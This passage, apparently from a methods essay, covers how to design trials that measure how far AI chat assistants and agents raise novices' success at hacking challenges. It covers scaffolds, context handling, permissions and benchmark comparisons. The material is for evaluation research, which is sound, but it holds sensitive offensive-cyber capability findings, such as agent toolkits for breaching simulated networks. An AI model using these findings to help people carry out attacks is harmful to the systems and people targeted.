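| Model effect | New model against old, same interface | 55 points in the agent, 20 in chat | In this interface, the newer model raises novices' success | Forecasts of what better models will add |

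A product difference compares two products as sold, so in a real trial their budgets, filters and default settings would also differ. That is fine if the decision is about those products, but the comparison has to match the real alternatives. If the company will put the new model into its chat product anyway, attackers will succeed 30% of the time without the agent, and releasing the agent will raise that rate by 50 points, not the 70 measured against the old chatbot. The old chatbot is the right comparison only if people would otherwise use it.

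*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined until researchers specify an actor with motives and resources, and says that the definition should follow from an explicit model of the risk. A company worried about teenagers with free accounts would need different products and participants in its study arms than one worried about a funded criminal group.

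The interface effect matters to someone deciding whether agents need restrictions that chatbots don't. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that agent products must ask a human before running certain commands. If the new model succeeded for 75% of novices in chat and 80% in the agent, the rule would burden legitimate users and prevent little, since attackers could switch to chat. If it succeeded for only 30% in chat and 80% in the agent, restricting the agent could prevent many more attacks. The regulator should use the figure for the model that current products run, because the 15 points measured with the old model would badly understate a 50-point effect.

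The study also needs to define "the same model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) concludes that no single definition can draw the boundary between a model and the system around it, and proposes a conceptual definition and a separate operational one. A trial needs an operational definition to decide, for example, whether a change in reasoning effort counts as a change of model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. If a trial matched only the model's name, its chat arm could run at minimal effort and its agent arm at high effort, and the benefit of longer reasoning would be counted as part of the interface effect.

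Because models change often, the model effect is useful for forecasting what the next one will add. In the example, someone who tracked progress only through chat would have seen a gain of 20 points and missed the 55-point gain in the agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls testing every model in the same scaffold a *locked-harness protocol*, and cautions that the resulting ranking of models holds only for that scaffold. Forecasts based on one scaffold have the same limit, and scaffolds will improve too.

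Whichever estimand the researchers choose, the claim should name both sides of the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template that includes the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the alternative and the study period. For the interface effect, the claim might read: "Among novices attempting these six challenges, assignment to the agent rather than chat, with the new model in both arms, raised the completion rate by 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 65) over one eight-hour session." A claim about "the effect of AI agents on hacking" would leave out the model, the alternative and the people.

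### Dividing up the 70 points

How much of the 70-point product difference comes from the model and how much from the interface depends on which is changed first. Starting from the old chatbot, changing the model adds 20 points, and then changing the interface adds 50. If the interface is changed first instead, it adds 15 points, and the model then adds 55.

The gap between those figures is the interaction:

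80 − 30 − 25 + 10 = 35 points.

If the two changes had added up, the new model in the agent would have reached 10 + 20 + 15 = 45%. The remaining 35 points appear only when both changes are made together. The success rates alone don't show why, but perhaps the old model makes too many mistakes to benefit from running its own commands, and the new model can't use its ability while a novice pastes in only part of the output.

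An interaction can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a scaffold with strong self-checking helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. If newer models are more cautious, the scaffold would help less with each release.

Averaging the two orders is one way to avoid choosing between them. The model then gets (20 + 55) / 2 = 37.5 points and the interface gets (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5, which add up to 70. Each component gets its effect on the old chatbot plus half of the interaction. But the even split is a convention, and nothing in the data supports it over another split.

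Chat users gain 20 points from the new model and agent users gain 55, so the 37.5-point average describes neither group. It is the average gain in a population where half the people use chat and half use the agent, whichever model they have. If 90% used the agent, the average gain would be 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 20 = 51.5 points. The interface's 32.5-point share also doesn't predict the effect of removing agents from the market, which would lower the success of people using the new model by 50 points. A report that gives only the averages leaves out the separate figures that a regulator or forecaster needs.

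The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The new model multiplies the success rate by 3 in chat (from 10% to 30%) and by 3.2 in the agent (from 25% to 80%), so the interaction nearly disappears when measured in ratios. It multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 3.9 in chat and by 12 in the agent, so the interaction is large again when measured in odds. Percentage points are usually the best scale for risk because they translate directly into the number of additional people who succeed, but researchers who report "no interaction" should say which scale they used.

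### Whole systems or separate components

Evaluators disagree about which of these differences deserves the most attention. Some think a study should measure the complete system, because that is what attackers use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's account of agent evaluations, treats the scaffold as part of what an evaluation tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise treats benchmark scores as results of a model paired with a scaffold. On this view, using the same scaffold for two models can make the trial less realistic. A scaffold designed around one model may make another perform worse, and the trial would then measure a system that nobody would choose.

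Others want to separate the components because complete systems change quickly. A product difference measured in March could be out of date by May because the company has replaced the model, and no one could work out the new difference from the old one. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) adds that extra guidance, more computation, limits on what an agent may do and chances to repair mistakes can all change how well the agent performs. Someone who knows only the whole system's score can't tell which of these to restrict.

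Zhang and colleagues argue that people read the same score as a property of the model, as a sign of progress in the field, and as a property of the deployed agent, and that only the last reading is well defined without further comparisons. In their example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point difference among six leading models in the standardised scaffold.

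Zhang and colleagues conclude from such figures that the scaffold often matters more than the model, but they limit the claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability. The result also depends on the choice of models, as in the grid of Tang and colleagues, and these six were all leading models. An uplift trial that gives its chat arm last year's model and its agent arm this year's can easily fall outside the limits of the claim.

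Work by Hardy and colleagues suggests a way to treat the disagreement as a choice of what to measure. They estimated how reliably scores on nine benchmarks from a public agent leaderboard rank complete systems and the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A good fit between a model and a scaffold counts as signal when ranking systems but as error when ranking models.

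The high figures for systems don't show that whole-system studies are better science. Ranking fixed systems is an easier job, because everything that distinguishes one system from another counts towards the answer. The low figures for models do show the price of making a claim about models from one or two scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows without limit, reliability for models approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit) / n),

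where V(model) is the variance of the lasting differences between models, V(fit) is the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold can never bring reliability above 0.5, however many tasks the researchers add, while three scaffolds raise the ceiling to 0.75. In the leaderboard data, unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.10.

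Many of these estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. They also come from agents working alone on tasks such as programming and web browsing, so they don't measure how large V(fit) is when novices direct agents in a hacking trial. The ceiling would still apply to such a trial because it follows from arithmetic. Adding challenges to a trial with one agent product would not make its result generalize to other models.

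The two approaches suit different decisions, so they conflict less in practice than they seem to. If a decision concerns a product as researchers tested it, the whole-system comparison is enough, and separating the components would waste participants. If the decision concerns a change to one part, or a combination that doesn't exist yet, the whole-system comparison can't support it. Researchers can calculate the product difference from the four numbers in the example, but they can't recover those numbers from the product difference alone.

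A study can both cross models with scaffolds and include complete systems in their native form as reference points, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) does. In a trial with human participants, each extra combination requires more people as well as more computing time, so researchers may only be able to test the combination that their decision depends on.

### How the interface changes the operator

Researchers choose the model, scaffold, permissions and budget, but participants decide how to work, and the interface influences what they decide. A novice who would have to run every command in a chat arm may, with an agent, read each step carefully, glance at the screen every ten minutes or go for coffee. In the notation above, operator behaviour isn't a free input. It is itself an outcome, Oᵢ(m, s, p, b), and what a trial normally observes is

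Yᵢ(m, s, p, b, Oᵢ(m, s, p, b)).

The interface effect therefore includes any change the interface causes in participants' behaviour. Including those changes is usually right when the question is about risk. If agents help novices succeed mainly by keeping them from giving up, then more novices succeed, and a regulator should count them. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI tools can change the nature of the task itself, so higher scores don't prove greater human skill. This matters less for a study of misuse than for a study of education, because the damage from an attack doesn't depend on how much the attacker learned. It does matter for claims about what novices could do after losing access to the agent.

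Comparing only participants who behaved alike, such as those who kept working until the end, can badly mislead researchers who want to remove the behavioural part of the difference. Suppose that 50% of participants would persist in either arm, 40% would persist only with the agent, and 10% would give up in both. In the first group, 60% succeed with either interface. In the second, 30% succeed with the agent. Nobody succeeds after giving up.

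The success rate is then 30% in the chat arm and 42% in the agent arm, so the agent adds 12 points. Among participants who persisted, however, the rate is 60% in the chat arm and about 47% in the agent arm. The agent seems to lower success by 13 points, although it made nobody less likely to succeed. This second comparison sets the most determined half of the chat arm against nearly everyone in the agent arm, so it loses the benefit of random assignment.

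*Mediation analysis* is a more careful way to separate the two parts. It divides an effect into an indirect part, which works through an intermediate step such as behaviour, and a direct part, which doesn't. It needs strong assumptions, and VanderWeele and Hernan note that those behind one common definition of these parts may fail even if researchers randomise both the treatment and the intermediate step.

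The intermediate step also needs a precise definition. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone and examined whether physical activity explained the effect on leg function. The analysis had to assume that every way of reaching a given level of activity has the same effect, which the paper considers only approximately true at best. "Supervising the agent" is even vaguer. A person who reads every command because training taught them what to look for may catch more mistakes than one who reads every command because a pop-up window requires a click.

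Recording what participants do is useful even without such an analysis. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that a good uplift study should aim to describe how AI changes the way people work with their tools, rather than only test whether uplift occurred. In that study, the AI system confused volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment, and an unpolished interface for video, voice and text made some of the problems worse. A success rate alone would not have separated the effects of the invented details from those of the interface. A release decision still needs the success rate, but researchers running a hacking trial can also log commands, interruptions and idle time with little extra effort.

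Researchers can also equalise what they give participants without equalising how participants use it. Both arms can get the same amount of training and the same written goal, while participants remain free to supervise as closely as they like. Requiring participants to approve every command changes the interface, so the trial no longer measures the agent as most people would use it. If a regulator is considering such an approval rule as a safeguard, the rule needs its own arm.

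## Choosing the scaffold and its context handling

Researchers who hold the model fixed still have to choose the software around it, called the scaffold, in both the chat and agent arms. Published results vary on how much this choice matters. In some tests, changing the scaffold made a difference of more than 30 percentage points with the same model, while in others the effect was hardly distinguishable from the variation between runs of the same scaffold.

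### What a scaffold does around each command

A scaffold sends the model the participant's goal along with a preamble containing the system prompt and tool descriptions. It resends the whole preamble at every step. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three scaffolds for coding agents. The preamble was about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small scaffold, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

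The tool format determines how the model can act. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. Extra tools can help, but the model can also choose the wrong one or give it incorrect inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after developers cut its tools from fifteen to two. Some scaffolds also make the model write a plan before it acts, or keep showing it a list of unfinished steps.

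Scaffolds often put a time limit on each command. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds by default. Many hacking commands, such as scanning a whole network or trying to crack a password, take longer. The model has to run these in the background and retrieve the output later. If it doesn't, it may proceed as if a scan that was cut off had found nothing.

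A scaffold may also check the model's work. In a CTF challenge, it could submit the model's flag immediately and return the result to the model, so that a wrong guess doesn't end the run. The run can also end when the model signals that it has finished. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* divides a scaffold's jobs into observation, context, control, action, state and verification, which is a convenient checklist for comparing two scaffolds.

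### Long sessions in a chat window and in an agent

Suppose an attack takes 100 commands and each prints 2,000 tokens of output, for a total of 200,000, while the model's context window holds 150,000. In the chat arm, a participant who pastes in a tenth of the output uses only 20,000 tokens, which fits easily but may leave out a useful line. In the agent arm, the model receives all the output, and its window is full after about 75 commands.

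Scaffolds handle a full context window in different ways. Mini-SWE-agent ends the run. *Rolling truncation* drops the oldest text, so if command 5 revealed a password, the password disappears at about command 80. *Compaction* replaces the old history with a summary, and the password survives if the summary includes it. A scaffold can also let the model write notes and carry only those notes forward.

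A scaffold can also lose the private reasoning that some models produce before they answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark's official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and it did not report a separate score for each change.

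OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT as well as in its coding agent, Codex, so compaction isn't unique to agents. But a research team that builds its own chat page through a company's API could leave such settings off without noticing, and would then be testing a weaker assistant than the one people use. Researchers can match this part of context handling between the arms, though they can't match who selects the command output.

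Participants also remember things themselves. A chat user who noticed a password may have written it down and can paste it again fifty commands later, while someone who left an agent to work alone may never have seen it. A long session can therefore hurt either arm, and researchers who use only short challenges will learn little about this effect.

### Large effects with the same model

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle games, later tested a newer OpenAI model in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results from September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they came from different reasoning settings, so the table compares the scaffolds at equal settings.

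| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The reasoning setting mattered a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. A model that loses track of the rules has to work them out again, and longer reasoning at each move can partly make up for that. These games depend unusually heavily on memory, so the gap is probably near the upper end of the effect context handling can have. Long attack chains also depend on memory to some extent, but short web challenges depend on it very little. The score also depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people, so it is not the share of games solved.

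Such gaps make it easy to credit the model with gains that came from the scaffold. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the newer Astra scored at most 62.7%, a difference of about 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison that put the difference at 92 points, because it used the 99.9% Astra scored in a different harness.

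Programming scores also differ widely between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite results on 50 programming tasks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a scaffold designed for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. With the same change, GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points.

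The scaffolds on public leaderboards come from different teams and differ in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They combined three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real open-source programs, and ran each combination twice with the same 50-step limit. The minimal scaffold had wordy tool descriptions, no retries and no way to shorten old text. The intermediate scaffold fixed these weaknesses, and the full one also checked the model's work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Scores varied by 8.5 to 13 points across scaffolds for a given model, but by 2.5 to 5 points across models for a given scaffold.

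Two design choices favour that result. The models had nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and one scaffold, the minimal one, was deliberately poor. Without it, the choice of scaffold moved scores by 1.5 to 9 points. The differences between models may also be largely noise. If two runs of the same setup disagree on 13% of tasks, a rate that Liu and Han measured on hard tasks from this benchmark, then two-run averages over 100 tasks would differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The 13-point scaffold effect is far too large to be explained this way, but rerunning a single scaffold could have produced several of the "ranking reversals" that Zhang and colleagues count between models.

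### Small effects, and why a rerun matters

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then reran many of the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Each scaffold performed best for some models.

On 445 further tasks with four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, although one scaffold's preamble is about twenty times as long as the other's. A single run on these tasks can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

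Some pairings of model and scaffold did show real effects, but in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds on the large task set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, solving 27 of 45 in both runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Researchers therefore can't rely on a pilot with one model to choose a scaffold for another.

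Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on 642 programming tasks, using three models in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. The scaffold affected token use more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

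Overall, the scaffold accounted for 0.29% of the variance in whether a task was solved, and the model for 2.65%. Even a small share of variance can reflect a sizeable difference in success rates. If 30% of people succeed in one arm and 40% in another of the same size, the 10-point difference explains only about 1% of the variance, because most of the variation is between people in the same arm. Comparing the variance across scaffolds with the variance across models is more informative. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the variance of scores across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. The same calculation on the scores of Dan and colleagues gives about 0.2 times.

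In another test, agents did no better in scaffolds with more features. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests in mini-SWE-agent and three other scaffolds. None of the others raised a model's pass rate, and in five of the twelve comparisons the confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero. The time limits also differed, because the other scaffolds could limit each tool call but not total tool time. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke working parts of the program in 26% of the chains with mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% with the others. Because this rate depends on the scaffold, it is better described as an interaction between model and scaffold than as a property of the model, which is what the paper calls it.

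### What could explain the disagreement

The effect of context handling depends partly on how much a session relies on earlier text. It changes the result only when the session outgrows the context window and the model could otherwise have succeeded. Dan and colleagues gave their models a window of a million tokens, so context handling had little chance to matter. Liu and Han cite a study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the window was only 20,000 tokens. In their own data, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B, but mostly on tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds.

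A faulty connection between scaffold and test can produce an even larger gap. Liu and Han mention a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gap comes from the adapter, not from the model or the scaffold's design. Dan and colleagues could install OpenCode and Pi on some of the test systems only after patching. If they had counted those runs as failures, they would have reported a scaffold effect that was caused by missing system software. Small scaffolds aren't necessarily poor, though, since mini-SWE-agent was competitive in most of these tests.

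Scores near the ceiling also hide differences between scaffolds. GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% of the 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so no other scaffold could have added more than 4.4 points. Rerun noise explains some of the smaller published gaps. In another study that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten repeats of an unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. That spread casts doubt on a 3-point gain from one run, but not on a drop from 68% to 34%.

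Newer models may depend less on their scaffolds than the 2025 models behind the gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but the evidence is mixed. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, or used a Claude Code release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task. But the scores of GPT-6 Astra, an even newer model, differed by more than 35 points between scaffolds. Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on sessions from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

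For programming tasks, a working scaffold seldom changes the average score by more than about 5 points. Most of the larger gaps have a specific cause, such as lost reasoning, a bad adapter or a poor match between model and scaffold. It is less certain that this also holds for hacking.

### Evidence from hacking tasks

Tang and colleagues' grid of 12 combinations showed that scaffolds can matter a lot in CTF challenges, though the hardware and prompts changed along with the scaffold. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* covers more models, but it is a security company's own benchmark. Its agents had no internet access, and it counted the best of three runs for each challenge. The results for two of the models show how much the choice of scaffold can change a comparison. Gemini CLI is Google's counterpart to Claude Code.

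| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Which model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 47.6% | 44.7% | Opus by 2.9 points |
| Gemini CLI | 26.2% | 47.0% | Gemini by 20.8 points |
| OpenCode | 36.8% | 15.5% | Opus by 21.3 points |

The two models score almost the same when each runs in its own developer's scaffold, but when both run in the same scaffold, either one can appear more than 20 points better, depending on which scaffold is used.

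The results by category suggest that OpenCode's weakness depended on the model and the task. On 31 web challenges, Opus 4.6 scored 41.9% in both OpenCode and Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 41.9% in Claude Code but only 9.7% in OpenCode. Something went wrong when Gemini ran in OpenCode, perhaps in the connection between the two. For Opus 4.6, most of OpenCode's deficit came from tasks that required finding known types of vulnerability in source code, where Opus scored 15.1%, compared with 49.4% in Claude Code. The published figures don't show whether the model missed the flaws or reported them in a form that the scoring program rejected. Wiz also averages over five categories but lists results for only four, and its best-of-three scores hide the variation between runs.

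Hardy and colleagues measured how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Their estimates ran from 0.15 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.58) on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) on one where agents reproduce published research. The intervals are wide, but researchers who test two models in one agent product still shouldn't assume that the better model would also perform better in another.

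Different scaffolds may also solve different challenges. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), one model attempted 33 CTF challenges in four scaffolds, which together solved 17. The paper attributes this coverage to the variety of scaffolds, but four runs in one scaffold would also solve more than a single run, since reruns succeed on partly different tasks. Variety explains the coverage only if four different scaffolds together solve more challenges than four runs in the best one.

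Experiments with older models add little here, because those models solved few challenges. *CTFusion* (2026) tested two agents built for CTF challenges in live contests, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent solved an average of 7.2% of the challenges and the other 5.3%.

### One scaffold, the best for each model, or several

Using one simple scaffold throughout suits a trial that compares two or more models, because it keeps the agent software constant and researchers can freeze it. Popular commercial agents, by contrast, release more than two versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. *Cochise* (2026) presents a reference scaffold for research on automated penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). The scaffold puts models from different companies behind one interface for this kind of comparison. The paper also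 raises the possibility that specialised security scaffolds only make up for weaknesses that better models won't have.

However, a simple scaffold may hold the agent arm back. If it ends a run when the context window fills up, novices will fail long attack chains that a commercial agent would have completed, and the measured advantage over chat will be too small. A scaffold shared across models may also suit one much better than the others, as it did in Wiz's results.

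Giving each model its best scaffold comes closer to what a capable attacker would use, and it is the natural choice when the trial compares products. The chat arm then needs equally good software, either the model's own chat product or a page with the same settings for keeping reasoning and compacting old text. Researchers should also pick the best scaffold using challenges that are not in the trial. If they test five equally good scaffolds whose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average overstate that scaffold's true performance by about 3.5 points.

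Using several scaffolds supports a broader claim but divides the participants. With 90 people in one agent arm and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points. If those people are split evenly across three scaffolds, the margin for each group of 30 is about ±18 points. The average over the three is as precise as before, but a bad pairing of model and scaffold would be hard to spot. Running several scaffolds without participants first, then giving people one or two of them, costs much less. Those runs can reveal a bad pairing, but they don't show which scaffold a novice can supervise.

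For a trial with one model, the best default is to compare the model's own commercial agent, frozen at one version, with a chat page that has the same context settings. Running the model in a simple second scaffold, without participants, then provides a check. In the available evidence, most working scaffolds perform about equally well, so time is better spent making sure that the chosen one works with this model and these challenges than on a long search for the best one.

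### Telling a broken scaffold from a weak model

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can run the challenge author's own solution through the agent's tools, command by command. If it fails, the scaffold or the test system is at fault, and no model could have succeeded using that solution. Dan and colleagues similarly confirmed that the reference solution passed and an empty answer failed on every task in their benchmark.

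A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that a weak model looks strong. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a data-collection test on which Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission, and the scoring rewarded the form of an answer over its content. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and scored the answers against the correct records, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Neither change alone was enough to separate the models. For a hacking trial, the equivalent check is to replace the model with a fixed list of standard commands and see how many challenges the agent still solves.

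How failed runs ended can also point to a scaffold fault. When Liu and Han investigated OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B, they found that 34 runs had stopped because a single response reached its maximum length, and all but one failed. Responses reached Claude Code's own maximum in 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue. This suggests a fault in OpenCode but doesn't prove it, because models tend to write the longest responses on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han then raised the limit and reran the affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is consistent with a fault but not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

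Swapping one component at a time narrows the cause further. If the same model does well in a second scaffold, the model isn't too weak for the challenges. If a second model also does well in the suspect scaffold, the scaffold can work, and the problem is in how the original model and scaffold work together. Each of these runs needs to be repeated, because a single result may be noise.

Researchers who read only a model's output can misjudge why it performs poorly. OpenAI's researchers saw GPT-5.6 Sol spend a long time on each move and make little progress, which looked like a lack of ability. They found the cause when they examined how the scaffold handled the model's earlier reasoning and moves. Researchers running a trial should therefore log the exact text the model receives at every step, in both the chat and agent arms. They can also test each arm's context handling directly by placing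 a made-up password early in a long session and asking for it once the history has outgrown the context window.

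## Matching shell, software and network access

Once researchers have chosen a scaffold, they have to decide what the model inside it may do. Evaluators often grant several permissions at once. A prompt in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the model a shell on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security programs, and lets it install more software with administrator rights. Installation programs normally fetch software from a server, so the model also needs a network connection. Evaluators can grant or withhold most of these permissions separately. When AISI reviewed the available sandboxes, it found that some run a model's code but block its internet access.

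Any permission that differs between the chat and agent arms becomes part of a bundled treatment.

### Six permissions and who holds them

| Permission | Usual holder in a chat arm | Usual holder in an agent arm | Effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the attacking machine | The person | The model, sometimes with the person's approval | None to correct, because this is the difference under study |
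| Administrator rights on that machine | The person, or neither if the organisers lock the machine | The model in some studies, neither in others | Favours the arm with the rights, on challenges that need them |
| Preinstalled security software | The person, on whatever machine they use | The model, in its sandbox | Favours the better-equipped machine |
| Installing more software | The person | The model, if it has the rights and a source of downloads | Favours the arm that can replace a missing program |
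| Reaching the test network | The person | The model | Makes most challenges impossible for the arm without it |
| Reaching the internet | The person, and sometimes the model through a search tool | The model through its shell, and often the person too | Favours the arm with access, through useful tools or leaked solutions |

Some chat products can run code on the company's servers. The model can then test a decryption script, but it usually can't reach the target, because those servers have no route to the test network. A study should therefore record whether the model can run code and, if so, on which machine.

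People and models can share a permission, such as permission to run commands. When AISI searched its own systems for flaws, a researcher directed a coding agent that could propose actions but needed the researcher's approval before running each one.

Uplift depends on what the person and the model can do together. If an agent lacks administrator rights, a participant who notices the problem and has the password can help, though the interruption takes time. Tang and colleagues ruled out such help in some of their prompts for Claude Code, which allowed the agent to install any tools it needed "by any methods" but told it not to ask the operator anything. The installation still fails if the agent's account lacks the necessary rights, because a prompt can't grant them.

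Mismatched permissions can hide most of the agent arm's advantage. Suppose a trial has six equally hard challenges, and that with equal permissions participants would solve 30% of them in the chat arm and 50% in the agent arm. Two challenges need administrator rights, which the chat participants have and the agent arm lacks. The agent arm can succeed only on the other four, so its solve rate falls to 4/6 × 50%, or about 33%, and its measured advantage falls from 20 percentage points to about 3.

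The bias can equally favour the agent. Chat participants might work on their own laptops, with few security programs, while the agent has a well-equipped Kali machine. The direction of the bias depends on what each arm lacked, so a general rule such as "agent results are too high" can't correct for differences in permissions.

### The same model with different tools

The clearest measurement of the effect of preinstalled software comes from *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, an April 2026 study of ten models on the 200 public challenges in NYU CTF Bench. It used a factorial design, which tests combinations of components to estimate the effect of each. A Kali machine with more than 100 preinstalled security tools raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points over Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, equivalent to 19 challenges.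 By comparison, the two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were 7 points apart, at 59% and 52%.

Extra advice helped much less than extra software. Automatically written prompts and tips for each category of challenge often made results worse on well-equipped machines. A team that adds instructions to make up for a missing tool may therefore get even worse results.

If the true interface effect is 20 points, putting only the agent arm on Kali could make it look like about 30. But the 9.5-point difference comes from agents working alone, and it could be larger or smaller for people. Novices may benefit less from having a hundred security programs installed because they don't know what most of them do. They could also benefit more, because a chat assistant can name the right program and they would otherwise have to work through installing it.

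A more elaborate set of tools can have a far larger effect. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, describes a toolkit for attacking networks in which an intruder must pass through several machines. The model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a network, and conventional software works out and runs the commands. With the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one critical asset in 37 of 40 simulated networks. The best system that gave the same model an ordinary shell did so in 3.

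Incalmo provides extra programs and stores what the attack has discovered in a database that the model can query. The 34-network difference therefore combines the effects of new tools, automated execution and better context handling. According to Anthropic's summary of an earlier version, the researchers built some of the tooling with these test scenarios in mind, so the toolkit would probably help less on unfamiliar networks. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

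PentestGPT, one of the comparison systems, worked much like a chat arm because it recommends commands to a human operator. Singer and colleagues entered its recommendations by hand, and it never got past six commands in these networks before stopping. However, the operators contributed nothing of their own, whereas a participant in a real chat arm could have told the assistant to continue.

Newer models depend less on the Incalmo toolkit, at least on some networks. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 only a shell and Kali Linux on a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, while the older Sonnet 3.5 had failed without Incalmo. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 85%. On 5 of the 9 networks tested, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. These results date from January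 2026 at the latest, so stronger models may have narrowed the gap since.

The benefit of a toolkit depends on both the model and the network, so researchers can't subtract a fixed number of points to account for it. If they want to include one, they can install it on every participant's machine. Chat participants can run it following the model's advice, and the agent can run it directly.

### Internet access and leaked solutions

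An internet connection lets people and agents download tools, but it may also let them look up the answer. Researchers sometimes treat internet access as part of the scaffold. For example, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) counted web search as one of four agent scaffolds. In an uplift trial it is better to treat internet access separately, because the control group may have it too.

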